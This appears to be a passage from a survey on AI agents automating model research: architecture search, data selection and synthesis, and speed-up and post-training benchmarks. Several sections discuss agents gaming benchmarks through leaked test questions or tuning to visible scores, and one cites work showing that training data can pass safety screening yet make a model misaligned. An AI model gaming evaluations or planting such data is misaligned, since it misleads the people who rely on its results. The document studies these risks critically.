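A language model's judgements of originality are not very reliable, and the system gave the Researcher three notes from the library every time. Still, the pattern fits the designs. The best ones mostly add gates and short convolutions to DeltaNet. A gate is a learned number that controls how much of a signal passes through. FusionGatedFIRNet, for example, runs short-range and long-range paths side by side and gives each its own gate, so both can be fully open at once. It arranges existing parts in a new way. More exotic ideas, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics, were rarer among the best 105 designs than among the rest.

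The team also had the system turn its findings into general rules and apply them to three other human-designed models with 340 million weights each. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. Only the gain for GLA, which is closely related to DeltaNet, is clearly larger than the sampling error.

People chose the baseline, the tests and the library of papers, and decided which designs to retrain, although the paper describes the loop as free of human intervention. At least one of these tasks, assembling the library, may not require people. When GPT-5.5 did it, a shorter search scored 2.55 out of 3, compared with 2.52 for the human library. That difference is smaller than the one between two runs with the human library.

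### AIRA and the search it builds on

The main part of Meta's system has a narrower task. The system grew out of *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which searches for better orders of attention and feed-forward layers. A Transformer alternates between these two kinds of layer, but a 32-layer model could arrange them in 2³² ways, more than 4 billion.

Composer chooses designs with Bayesian optimisation rather than a language model. This statistical method predicts from the results so far which design is worth trying next. Composer searches for a good pattern of 6 or 16 layers in tiny models, then enlarges the pattern by stacking or stretching it. Stacking repeats the whole pattern, while stretching lengthens each group of identical layers. For example, stretching can turn one attention layer and two feed-forward layers into two attention layers followed by four feed-forward layers.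 There are only 64 possible six-layer patterns, so a program could try them all.

The results depended heavily on the choice of proxy run. When Acun and colleagues shrank both the model and the web text used for training, the winning pattern barely beat Llama 3.2, Meta's Transformer, at a billion weights. Using small artificial token-manipulation puzzles led to better patterns, with less than an eighth of the compute needed to search with larger models on web text. The best patterns had two feed-forward layers for each attention layer and beat Llama 3.2 by 1.1 to 3.1 per cent on average. The conference version, *Composer* (Acun, 2026), reports an average gain of up to 2 to 2.1 per cent.

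Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, used language model agents for this kind of search. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to combine attention, feed-forward and Mamba layers. They tested designs with millions of weights and enlarged the best to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This produced 14 architectures, some made only of Transformer parts (AIRAformers) and some that also contain Mamba layers (AIRAhybrids). With a billion weights, AIRAformer-D was 2.4 per cent more accurate than Llama 3.2 on a set of language tests, and AIRAhybrid-D was 3.8 per cent more accurate.

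According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, people supplied the building blocks, the rules for combining them and the tests, and the billion-weight models were trained on a fixed number of tokens. As with ASI-Arch, that does not make the computation equal, because some layers need more of it per token than others. Meta has released neither the code nor the models, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

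Llama 3.2 is also a fairly easy baseline for a hybrid, since hybrids designed by people beat plain Transformers too. Those hybrids are a harder comparison, as are the ones found by Composer, a statistical search that doesn't use a language model. Pepe and colleagues state that their designs consistently beat Composer's. But Wizwand's *Language Model Evaluation on DCLM Core*, a web page that collects scores from papers, lists a Composer hybrid first on one group of tests with 49.3. AIRAhybrid-B follows with 49.1, while AIRAhybrid-D and an approximation of Nvidia's Nemotron-H both have 48.5. On HellaSwag, Wizwand's *Commonsense Reasoning on HellaSwag (Accuracy, Normalized Accuracy)* gives AIRAhybrid-D 44.3 per cent and an approximation of Nemotron-2 44.2 per cent, a difference of about ten questions. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the agents did about as well on these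 tests as human designers and Composer.

Pepe and colleagues also estimate that, as training computation grows, AIRAformer-C improves 54 per cent faster than Llama 3.2 and 71 per cent faster than Composer's best Transformer. These figures imply that Composer's design improves more slowly than Llama 3.2, although Composer's designs had beaten Llama 3.2 at every size tested, from 350 million to 3 billion weights.

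In the second part, AIRA-Design, 20 agents had more room for invention because they wrote new attention mechanisms and training programs as code. On Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs, their mechanisms came within 2.3 per cent of the best human result at matching documents and within 2.6 per cent at classifying text. On the Autoresearch benchmark, where a small language model has to train within a fixed time, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a training program that beat the best published result. So the agents most clearly outperformed people when arranging known layers and improving a training program.

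### One agent over ten weeks

Summary scores show little about how an agent searches. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed a single agent through more than a hundred experiments, which took about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time. The agent worked on an image classifier rather than a language model. The classifier was an unusual kind of Transformer in which attention compares channels (the different features a network detects, such as edges) instead of regions of the image.

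The agent made one change at a time. It read its research log, wrote down a proposal and the reasons for it, changed the code or settings, and submitted a training run. It kept the change if accuracy beat the current best and undid the change otherwise.

| Phase | Image collection | Proposals | Accepted | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 42 | 36% | 95.10% |
| 1b, with access to papers | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 38% | 96.59% |
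| 2, larger network | CIFAR-100 | 32 | 32% | 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet | 18 | 12% | 77.91% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 started at 69.67 per cent, and the first proposal accounted for 80 per cent of the total gain. It added feed-forward layers, which are standard in Transformers but were missing from the starting network. By the last 29 proposals of Phase 1, the agent was mostly adjusting settings. Six of those changes passed, with an average gain of 0.17 points, which is less than the standard error on CIFAR-10's usual 10,000 test images (about 0.2 points at the accuracy reached by then). Under the agent's rule, a lucky score also becomes the mark that every later proposal has to beat, so the rule itself may be part of the reason the agent seemed to run out of improvements.

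After the agent gained access to papers, the share of its proposals that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5 to 76 per cent, and it cited more than 24 papers. The researchers began to permit and encourage such changes at the same time, so access to papers may not explain all of the increase. The agent kept returning to a small group of famous papers and rarely used newer or less cited ones. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this to the language model, since nothing in its instructions favoured well-known work.

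In Phase 3 the agent adapted a method from one of those papers, Linformer, and gained 0.26 points on ImageNet. The new network was 20 per cent larger, and the gain was about equal to the standard error of the difference between two separate scores on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The agent's next five proposals were all variations on the same method, and all failed. During this period it wrote itself advice in its log, such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", and then proposed another small variation. A sixth proposal used a different operation and also failed.

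The agent sometimes departed from convention. Transformers usually split attention into several parallel "heads", but the agent twice found that a single head worked better for attention over channels, and used one. A human design for similar networks already had a single head. The agent was worse at recognising when an old result no longer applied. Blending pairs of training images had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on CIFAR-100, and the agent reconsidered such settings only after a person told it to.

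Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the caution to their own procedure, which keeps only the best design and so never returns to an earlier one or combines two failed ideas. They suggest keeping several designs and reserving some experiments for risky proposals. ASI-Arch already keeps a pool of 50 designs, yet about half of its ideas still came from its library of papers. Safdar and Saadeldin did only one run with one agent, so they cannot separate the effect of the procedure from that of the model. They also intervened several times, and before Phase 3 they gave the agent a list of five directions, all of which it used in some form.

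### Recording failures and comparing fairly

Many of these problems would be easier to judge if researchers published every attempt and compared designs under the same conditions. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name, launched from Shanghai AI Laboratory, that is meant for this. Contributors first post the proposed change, the baseline and the test plan. They must later submit the code, trained models and training logs, along with failed trials and the choices made during the search. Reviewers can therefore see how many attempts the winning design was chosen from.

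The new design and the baseline use the same training text, tokenizer and validation text. Contributors then train both at five computing budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and fit a curve to the results:

L(C) = L∞ + αC^(−γ)

L is the loss on unseen text, C is the computation, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. γ describes how quickly the loss falls as computation increases. If a design is better only at small budgets, its loss curve will meet the baseline's at a larger budget. In a second phase, both designs are trained at a size of one billion weights on about 160 billion tokens.

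Because the budget is set in operations, a design that needs more of them per token is trained on less text, unlike in the ASI-Arch comparison. The budget still doesn't account for training time, and a design can be slow for reasons that the number of operations does not capture. In the version of the procedure that uses the least compute, the new design is trained with the settings that worked best for the baseline, which may put it at a disadvantage if it is very different. The version that uses the most compute tunes the settings again for each design.

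A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, ASI-Arch's first tests used about 10¹⁷ operations, well below ArchSpace's smallest budget, and its largest tests used about 10²⁰, which matches ArchSpace's fifth budget. Wang and colleagues have so far supplied two baselines, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, both from human teams. Running ASI-Arch's five finalists through the same procedure would answer several of the open questions about them.

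### Use in released models

There appears to be no public report of a frontier model with an architecture designed by a language model agent. The open models whose designs are known use layers that people invented. Qwen3.5, for example, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of ordinary attention. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes Olala v1.0 Mini, a small model from November 2026 that combines 29 Mamba-3 layers with 7 attention layers. Automated search without agents has gone further. According to Acun and colleagues, Nvidia has used it to remove and replace blocks in trained Nemotron models.

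The lack of reports is weak evidence about what happens inside companies. Wang and colleagues note that even the developers of open models rarely explain which ideas they tried, which they dropped and why. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish their architectures, so one of them could be using an agent's design without anyone outside the company knowing.

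## Experiments on choosing and making training data

Changing a model's training text can help more than changing its architecture. In a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible, switching to a different collection of web pages cut training time by 27 per cent. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, note that most architecture changes produce smaller gains at this size. Agents can do much of the work of choosing data with ordinary programs, because it mostly involves writing a rule, running it and checking the resulting model's scores.

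### Changing only the data

If two models differ in architecture, training length and data, nobody can tell how much of the gap in their scores comes from the data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark to isolate the effect of the data. Participants select training text from a shared pool of web pages containing 240 trillion tokens. A fixed program trains a standard Transformer on each selection, with the same number of weights, training tokens and hyperparameter settings, and evaluates it on 53 tests. Any difference in the scores comes from the data or from chance variation in training, which Li and colleagues lacked the resources to study in detail.

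The main score, CORE, is an average over 22 of the tests. It first rescales each test so that guessing earns nothing:

(a − g) / (1 − g)

Here a is the model's accuracy and g is the accuracy of random guessing. A model that answers 55 per cent of four-option questions correctly scores 0.30/0.75, or 40 per cent.

With 1.4 billion weights, a model trained on web pages filtered only by simple clean-up rules scored 27.5. The score rose to 28.6 when a language model also judged whether each page was helpful, and to 30.2 when the pages were chosen instead by a classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words and needs much less computation. This classifier had learned to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of good example, answers to instructions and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. The choice of good examples had a large effect. At 6.9 billion weights, the model scored 41.0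 with a filter trained on these examples and 35.7 with one trained on Wikipedia pages. People's judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good pages.

Small models predicted the results of large ones fairly well. Across ten methods, the scores of models with 412 million weights had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion weights, and this rose to 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion. ASI-Arch's proxy runs were much less predictive, probably because its designs differed less from each other than these datasets did.

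A filter can also raise scores by accident if it tends to keep pages that contain the test questions. To check this, Li and colleagues removed all the text they could find that matched two of the tests and trained the model again. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, rose from 51.8 to 52.7 per cent, so leaked questions do not explain the gain from filtering.

### How a language model filters the web

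FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages that a language model helped to pick. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. They wanted to use Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights, to judge the pages, but could not run it on all of them. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the whole collection would have needed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twenty times as many as Li and colleagues used to train their longest-trained 7B model.

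The team had Llama 3 score 460,000 sampled pages for educational value, from 0 to 5. They prompted it to judge the pages with school-age pupils in mind, because it might otherwise favour highly technical ones. They then trained a small classifier to predict the scores, using 410,000 of the pages to train it and the other 50,000 to check it. An existing model turns each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the classifier learns how much weight to give each number. Scoring the whole collection with the classifier took 6,000 hours of processor time, and the team kept pages that scored 3 or more.

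A threshold of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of the original. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and of everyday language. They trained two models with 1.7 billion weights on 350 billion tokens each. The filtered text raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 per cent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57. The filter also favoured education and history over business, entertainment and travel, and the resulting model was worse at predicting text from forums and the general web.

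People later improved on both collections. In Li and colleagues' own comparison, a 7B model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8 per cent on MMLU with their data and 37.3 per cent with FineWeb-Edu. Nvidia's ClimbMix produced the 27 per cent speed-up when it replaced FineWeb-Edu in that contest. In each case, people chose what counted as a good page, and the language model or classifier applied their choice.

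### One request through Prompt2Model

Filtering works only if suitable text already exists. If it doesn't, a language model can write it, as one did for some of Orchestrator-8B's training tasks. *Prompt2Model* (Viswanathan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in a system that turns a written request into a small trained model. For example, a user might request a model that reads a passage and answers a question about it.

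1. GPT-3.5 separates the user's instruction from any worked examples that come with it.
2. A search program ranks the datasets on Hugging Face and shows the user the top 25. The user picks one, or none, and marks which columns hold the input and the answer.
3. GPT-3.5 writes more examples. Where it gives several answers to the same question, the system keeps the most common one.
4. GPT-3.5 describes an imaginary model that would suit the task. The system looks for real models with a similar description, favours those with many downloads, and here picks Flan-T5, which has 250 million weights.
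5. The system trains this model on both sets of examples for about an hour and tests it on examples that it held back.

The finished model gave the exact reference answer to 61.5 per cent of questions in SQuAD, a standard test, compared with 42.1 per cent for GPT-3.5. Exact matching counts a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently, so part of the gap may come from wording. The small model also did clearly better at converting dates and times to a standard form. It did worse at turning Japanese requests into Python code, scoring 13.1 to GPT-3.5's 37.3.

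Viswanathan and colleagues also compared sources of data for the question-answering task. They excluded SQuAD itself from the search, then trained the same model on each set.

| Training examples | Number | Exact answers (%) | Cost of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset found | 3,000 | 56.8 | about $0 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 3,000 | 44.2 | about $5 |
| Both | 6,000 | 61.5 | about $5 |
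| Written by people for SQuAD | 3,000 | 61.6 | about $540 |

The combination matched custom human data at a hundredth of the price. However, it was twice as large, and most of the result came from the existing dataset, which people had annotated for another purpose.

### Loss of variety

In an early test, 120 of 200 generated examples were duplicates. Showing GPT-3.5 a random sample of what it had already written cut this to 25. Even so, 45 of the 5,000 Japanese examples were ways of asking for the largest number in a list.

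Repetition becomes more serious when models train on the output of other models over several generations. Suppose one in 5,000 of the original examples covers a rare subject, and the next model trains on 5,000 examples drawn from its predecessor's output. The chance that the subject never appears in them is about 37 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for random search. Once the subject has disappeared, later generations have nothing to learn it from, and the same happens to other rare material until only the most common kinds of text remain. Researchers call this model collapse. Mixing in the original human text at every generation prevents complete loss, because the rare subject can come back. A system that designs and trains its own successors would therefore still need a store of human text, or another source of new information such as the results of running code.

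### Agents that write the selection rules

Since 2025, agents have begun to design the rules for selecting data as well as apply them. In AutoData, an agent writes a program that selects about 2.6 per cent of the pages in the ClimbMix dataset. The system trains four copies of a 125-million-weight model on part of the selection and reports their average score, which the agent uses to revise its program. Each search ran for 200 rounds, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Pro writing the programs. In one set of searches, the agents tried to improve the model's prediction of unseen text, and in another they tried to raise its CORE score.

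The rule that worked best for text prediction picks a third of its pages at random. It divides the remaining candidates into groups of three, scores each page for varied wording, predictability and normal length, adds random noise to the scores, and keeps the top page in each group. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues compared the winning rules with random choice and with three human-designed methods, two of which are in the table. The figures are in bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

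| Selection rule | 125 million weights | 537 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9484 | 0.7806 | 0.7055 |
| DataComp-LM's classifier, adapted | 0.9954 | 0.8202 | 0.7499 |
| RegMix (tuned mix of topics) | 0.9550 | 0.7848 | 0.7124 |
| Agent, searching for better prediction | 0.9475 | 0.7802 | 0.7065 |
| Agent, searching for better CORE | 0.9529 | 0.7791 | 0.7064 |

The agent's rules and random choice both easily beat the human-designed rules. People had already filtered ClimbMix carefully, and filtering it again mostly did harm. The agent's rules improved on random choice by at most about 0.2 per cent at any model size, and the improvement disappeared at 1.4 billion weights. The test on unseen text favours random choice, because that text was itself a random slice of ClimbMix. On CORE, the best agent rule scored 27.3 at the largest size and random choice scored 26.1, but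 the difference was not statistically significant.

A rule can also change the mixture of subjects during training. The controller in *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) reads the history of the run and sets the proportions for the next stretch. It is a Transformer trained only for this job, not a language model.

### A judge instead of a training run

In *Data Darwinism Part II*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that small training runs are unreliable for judging pretraining data, because differences between datasets often appear only after hundreds of billions of tokens, and rankings can reverse before then. Their system, DataEvolve, searches for good cleaning instructions without training any models during the search. One language model looks for faults in a sample of pages, and a second writes cleaning instructions. A third applies the instructions to 500 pages, and a fourth compares 50 of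 the cleaned pages with the originals and rates them from 1 to 10. The best instructions go into the next round with the fourth model's comments.

The system ran for 30 rounds on each of eight kinds of academic web text. The winning instructions were to remove menus, advertisements and repeated sentences, and to keep material such as equations, drug names and code. Applying them reduced 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. Mi and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion weights on 500 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 18 tests.

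| Training text | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Academic pages, uncleaned | 40.2 |
| Cleaned with lower-rated instructions | 41.2 |
| Cleaned with the best instructions | 44.1 |
| DataComp-LM's collection | 42.4 |

The gap between the two sets of instructions suggests that the judge's ratings are informative about the trained model. But four multiple-choice tests account for 88 per cent of the gain over uncleaned text, and the average gain on the other 14 tests is only 0.6 points. On those four, the model trained on uncleaned text scored close to random guessing. The model trained on cleaner text may have learned more facts, as Mi and colleagues believe, or it may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. They also did not remove test questions from the data, though any leaked questions were in the uncleaned text too.

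The comparison with human-built data is less informative, because DataComp-LM's collection covers the whole web, whereas the cleaned text is all academic. Mi and colleagues accept that this may not be entirely fair. DataComp-LM's text was still better on eight of the 18 tests. A fairer comparison would use cleaning instructions written by an expert for the same pages, but the study doesn't include one. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, also with 504 billion tokens, so it adds no separate evidence.

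### Choosing data for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that an agent can see the result of a full run after every change. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten rounds to choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for a 7-billion-weight model that answers questions about images. The table gives the average over eight tests.

| Choice of examples | Average score |
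|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 |
| Random, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
| Random, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| ARDS (human-designed) | 33.2 |
| ICONS (human-designed) | 33.3 |
| LESS (human-designed) | 33.6 |
| Claude Code, free to choose its approach | 33.7 |
| Claude Code, required to adapt a published method | 34.0 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

The agents' scores are the best of ten rounds, measured on the same eight tests that guided the search. Taking the best of ten raises the score of random choice by 0.6 points. If luck helped the agents by a similar amount, they did about as well as the human methods. The comparison with LESS is the closest to an equal budget, because LESS used about as much computing as ten rounds of the agent, and their scores are nearly equal.

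A second task, training a model from scratch to match images with captions, gives better evidence of the agents' ability. Claude Code averaged 0.166 over 38 tests, compared with 0.147 for the best filter supplied with the benchmark, and the difference is several times the variation between runs.

When free to choose, the agent mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources, and it tried a new type of strategy in only 27 per cent of rounds. Kang and colleagues then required it to pick and adapt a published method in every round, and the share rose to 67 per cent. One of these sessions reached 34.9, the highest score with selected examples. The selection rule in that session kept examples that were hard for the model but dropped the very hardest, which were likely to be faulty. A different procedure, which required the agent to justify each change with evidence from earlier runs, lowered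 the average score to 32.9.

A program checked every submission for text that overlapped with the test questions. Such checks look for matching words, so they can miss a reworded question. The risk was greater in another experiment, where the agent read the questions the model had got wrong and had another model rewrite training examples to address those weaknesses. The score rose to 34.7 after 20 rounds, compared with 32.6 for rewriting with a fixed template. New tests would be needed to tell how much of that gain would carry over to other questions. Checks for harmful content also have limits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

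### Making new examples after each result

Other agents write most of the training data themselves. In *Autodata* (2026), which is unrelated to the system with nearly the same name, an orchestrator directs a worker that writes tasks, a weak and a strong model that attempt them, and a judge that marks the answers. The orchestrator revises its instructions until the strong model succeeds and the weak one struggles, because the weak model should be able to learn from such tasks. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026) tests the trained model after every round and uses its failures to decide what to write next, because a model learns nothing from a valid example it has already mastered. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), the agent also designs the method for turning a model's mistakes into corrected examples.

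In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well four agents create training data for a model with 35 billion weights. The agents could revise the data after each training run, within a limit of 16 hours and $500. A fixed service handled the training and testing. Each agent worked on six benchmarks, half of them in software engineering, for a total of 24 searches.

In 14 of the 24, or 58 per cent, some later attempt beat the first. That is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. If an agent makes k attempts that are equally good and differ only by luck, the best will beat the first with probability

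1 − 1/k

which is 50 per cent for two attempts and 67 per cent for three. Luck was considerable here, since four of the benchmarks used only 100 questions each. Meng, Du and colleagues also report that 78 per cent of the searches that went on after their best attempt ended with a lower score, and that the rest only equalled it. No search could have done better by this measure, because an attempt that beat the best would have become the best. The number of such searches is more revealing: 23 of the 24 continued past their peak without improving on it. The quality of the data also depended on a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the example solutions for every agent.

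### Testing on questions the agent never sees

In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent picks data from Hugging Face over five rounds to improve a model in five subjects at once. The training method is fixed, apart from a few settings. PostTrainBench and most similar tests score an agent on the benchmark it works towards, so the agent can tune to that benchmark. *ParetoRSI-Gym* addresses this problem by showing the agent one set of results and scoring it on a hidden set. The hidden questions for code come from a different benchmark. For the other subjects, they are unused questions from the same benchmarks as the visible results, which is a less demanding check.

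The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised the hidden scores by an average of 2.3 points across three models with 3 to 7 billion weights. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised them by 0.6 points, and an open-source agent lowered them by 0.3. The table shows the hidden scores of two of the models before and after Claude's work, using the round with the best visible scores.

| Subject | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
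|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.3 → 61.0 | 38.9 → 34.6 |
| Science | 31.9 → 33.3 | 27.7 → 29.0 |
| Medicine | 39.4 → 43.7 | 23.7 → 38.5 |
| Finance | 24.5 → 24.5 | 17.6 → 19.6 |
| Code | 65.0 → 71.9 | 26.7 → 39.3 |

These figures imply that the third model, Olmo 3, hardly changed on average. Ministral's gain in medicine makes up over two fifths of the total. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute part of that gain to answer format, because the untrained model often failed to end with the letter of the answer it chose. Mathematics got worse in both models, a decline that an agent working on one subject at a time would never have seen.

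Later rounds often undid earlier progress. In seven of the nine pairings of agent and model, the round with the best visible scores came before the last round. In 24 of the 35 results for those pairings (seven pairings, five subjects each), the hidden score was lower after the last round than after that best round. The hidden questions weren't used to choose the best round, so this is more reliable evidence of decline than the figures from RSIBench-Data.

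The study compares each model only with its own starting point and includes no dataset built by people for comparison. It does show that the agents followed fixed patterns. Two runs by the same agent shared far more datasets than runs by different agents, and the overlap was no greater when both runs trained the same model. The agents also added fewer new datasets with each round, even when the scores had stopped improving.

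## Tests in which agents train a model to a fixed goal

In most of the data experiments, a fixed program trained the model and the agent chose only the training text. In other tests, researchers give an agent a graphics processor, a goal and a score, and let it change almost everything else. Some of these tests have a human result for comparison.

### Equal time for people and agents

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation METR, was an early test of this kind. It has seven tasks, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its result. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours, split across several attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high. The agents could write and test a solution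 more than ten times as fast as a person but gained less from extra time. They used 2024 models, so the exact ratios are out of date, but the results still show that changing the time limit can change whether people or agents score higher.

### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published a small system called autoresearch. It repeats four steps.

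1. The agent reads its instructions, the training script and earlier results, then edits the script.
2. The script trains a small language model for five minutes.
3. A program that the agent may not change measures the model's loss on unseen text (the validation loss).
4. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old script.

The loss is in bits per byte:

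BPB = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ) / (number of bytes in the text)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives a four-letter word a probability of 1/8, its loss on that word is 3 bits over 4 bytes, or 0.75 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes keeps the score comparable when an edit changes the vocabulary. Shorter tokens are easier to guess, so an edit that shortens them could lower the loss per token without improving the model's predictions of the text.

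Because the training time is fixed, a slower design trains on less text, unlike in ASI-Arch. But a five-minute limit favours edits that help early in training, and those may not help a run that lasts weeks.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that one agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes to the training code and the network's initial settings that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11 per cent faster. Luck in the search is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but he tested the changes together, so some may do nothing. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, reported a 19 per cent gain on a company model after 37 experiments overnight.

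Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that companies have used for years. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. A direct test would give a conventional search the same 700 runs, but Karpathy's published results include no such comparison.

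*AutoResearch-RL* (Jain, Yadav and Kotian, 2026) compares agents with random search. The human-written script scored 2.847 bits per byte. Random search over its settings lowered this to 2.791 after 93 runs, a language model to 2.734 after 88, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to 2.681 after 101. If these figures are right, random search achieved about half the language model's improvement. But the paper is hard to trust. It describes fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4, whose weights are not public, and lists "Claude AI" as an author. It also gives the number of overnight experiments as about 300 in one place and 101 in another. The scores look wrong too, since models of almost the same size in the AutoData experiments scored about 0.95.

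Better evidence comes from the digit-recognition experiment by Moloshnikov and colleagues, in which agents with a strong language model beat both random and evolutionary search by two or three points. In Meta's AIRA-Design, an agent beat the best published result on a benchmark based on autoresearch, but the comparison did not include a conventional search with the same budget either.

### Speeding up a small training run

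OpenAI uses a similar test but fixes the loss and measures the time. In the version that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, the agent gets one H100 graphics processor and has to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as it can. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

(t_baseline − t_trial) / t_baseline

The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, which means it trains about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. GPT-6 Astra did better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the test does not demonstrate an ability to design and run pretraining at the scale of a leading model.

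Before releasing each new Claude model, Anthropic gives it the same task, which is to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports a speed-up of 69.61 times for the later Mythos 5 on what appears to be the same test.

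A 4-fold speed-up halves the running time twice, and a 52-fold speed-up halves it nearly six times. How much an agent can speed up code depends on how wasteful the original is. Anthropic therefore warns against treating the figure as a real-world training speed-up, and considers the comparison between models more informative. Engineers have spent years removing waste from the code that trains leading models, so an agent would probably find much less to remove there.

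The comparison with people is less exact than the one between models, because Anthropic gives a time for the person but none for Claude. *RE-Bench* also found that people gained more than models from extra hours, so a person with several weeks might go well beyond 4 times. Still, a thirteenfold difference is large, and the models went from below the human figure to far above it in eleven months.

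### Post-training a model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten hours, one H100 and internet access to improve a pretrained model's score on a benchmark. This is a broader job than speeding up existing code, because the agent has to find or write its own data and training code. It may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or submit a different model. There are 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) with seven benchmarks.

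In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Gemma solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. Claude found a public dataset of coding exercises, wrote a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test, and began training on about 200,000 examples. The training timed out after almost six hours, with 38 per cent of its steps completed. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, restored a missing configuration file that the trained model needed to load, and reached 28.7 per cent. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3 per cent, about 40 minutes before the deadline. Claude's part of the work cost $4.62.

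The overall score compares each benchmark's base result, b, with the result of the version that the model's own developers post-trained, o. Each benchmark gets a weight in proportion to

1 / (o − b)

so closing the whole gap is worth the same on every benchmark. The base models score 7.5 overall and the official versions 51.1. An overall score S therefore means that the agent closed, on average, this share of the gap:

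(S − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5)

The best agent in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2, or 36 per cent of the way. Part of that distance is easy to cover, because base models often produce the right answer in the wrong form. They scored 18.1 without any training when their prompts included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going further would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output.

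Agents have since scored above 30. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists an official score of 33.8 for Claude Opus 4.8. In the paper's own tests, which used different supporting software and a less powerful processor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4, about two thirds of the way. It used distillation from a larger model in 10 of its 28 runs. The rules allow this, but part of the score then comes from the larger model's abilities.

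Results differ widely between benchmarks. The table uses figures from *TrainExplorer* (2026) for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, after GPT-5.6 Sol trained it separately for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (tool calls) | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.5 | 33.3 |
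| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Overall score | 36.5 | 44.8 |

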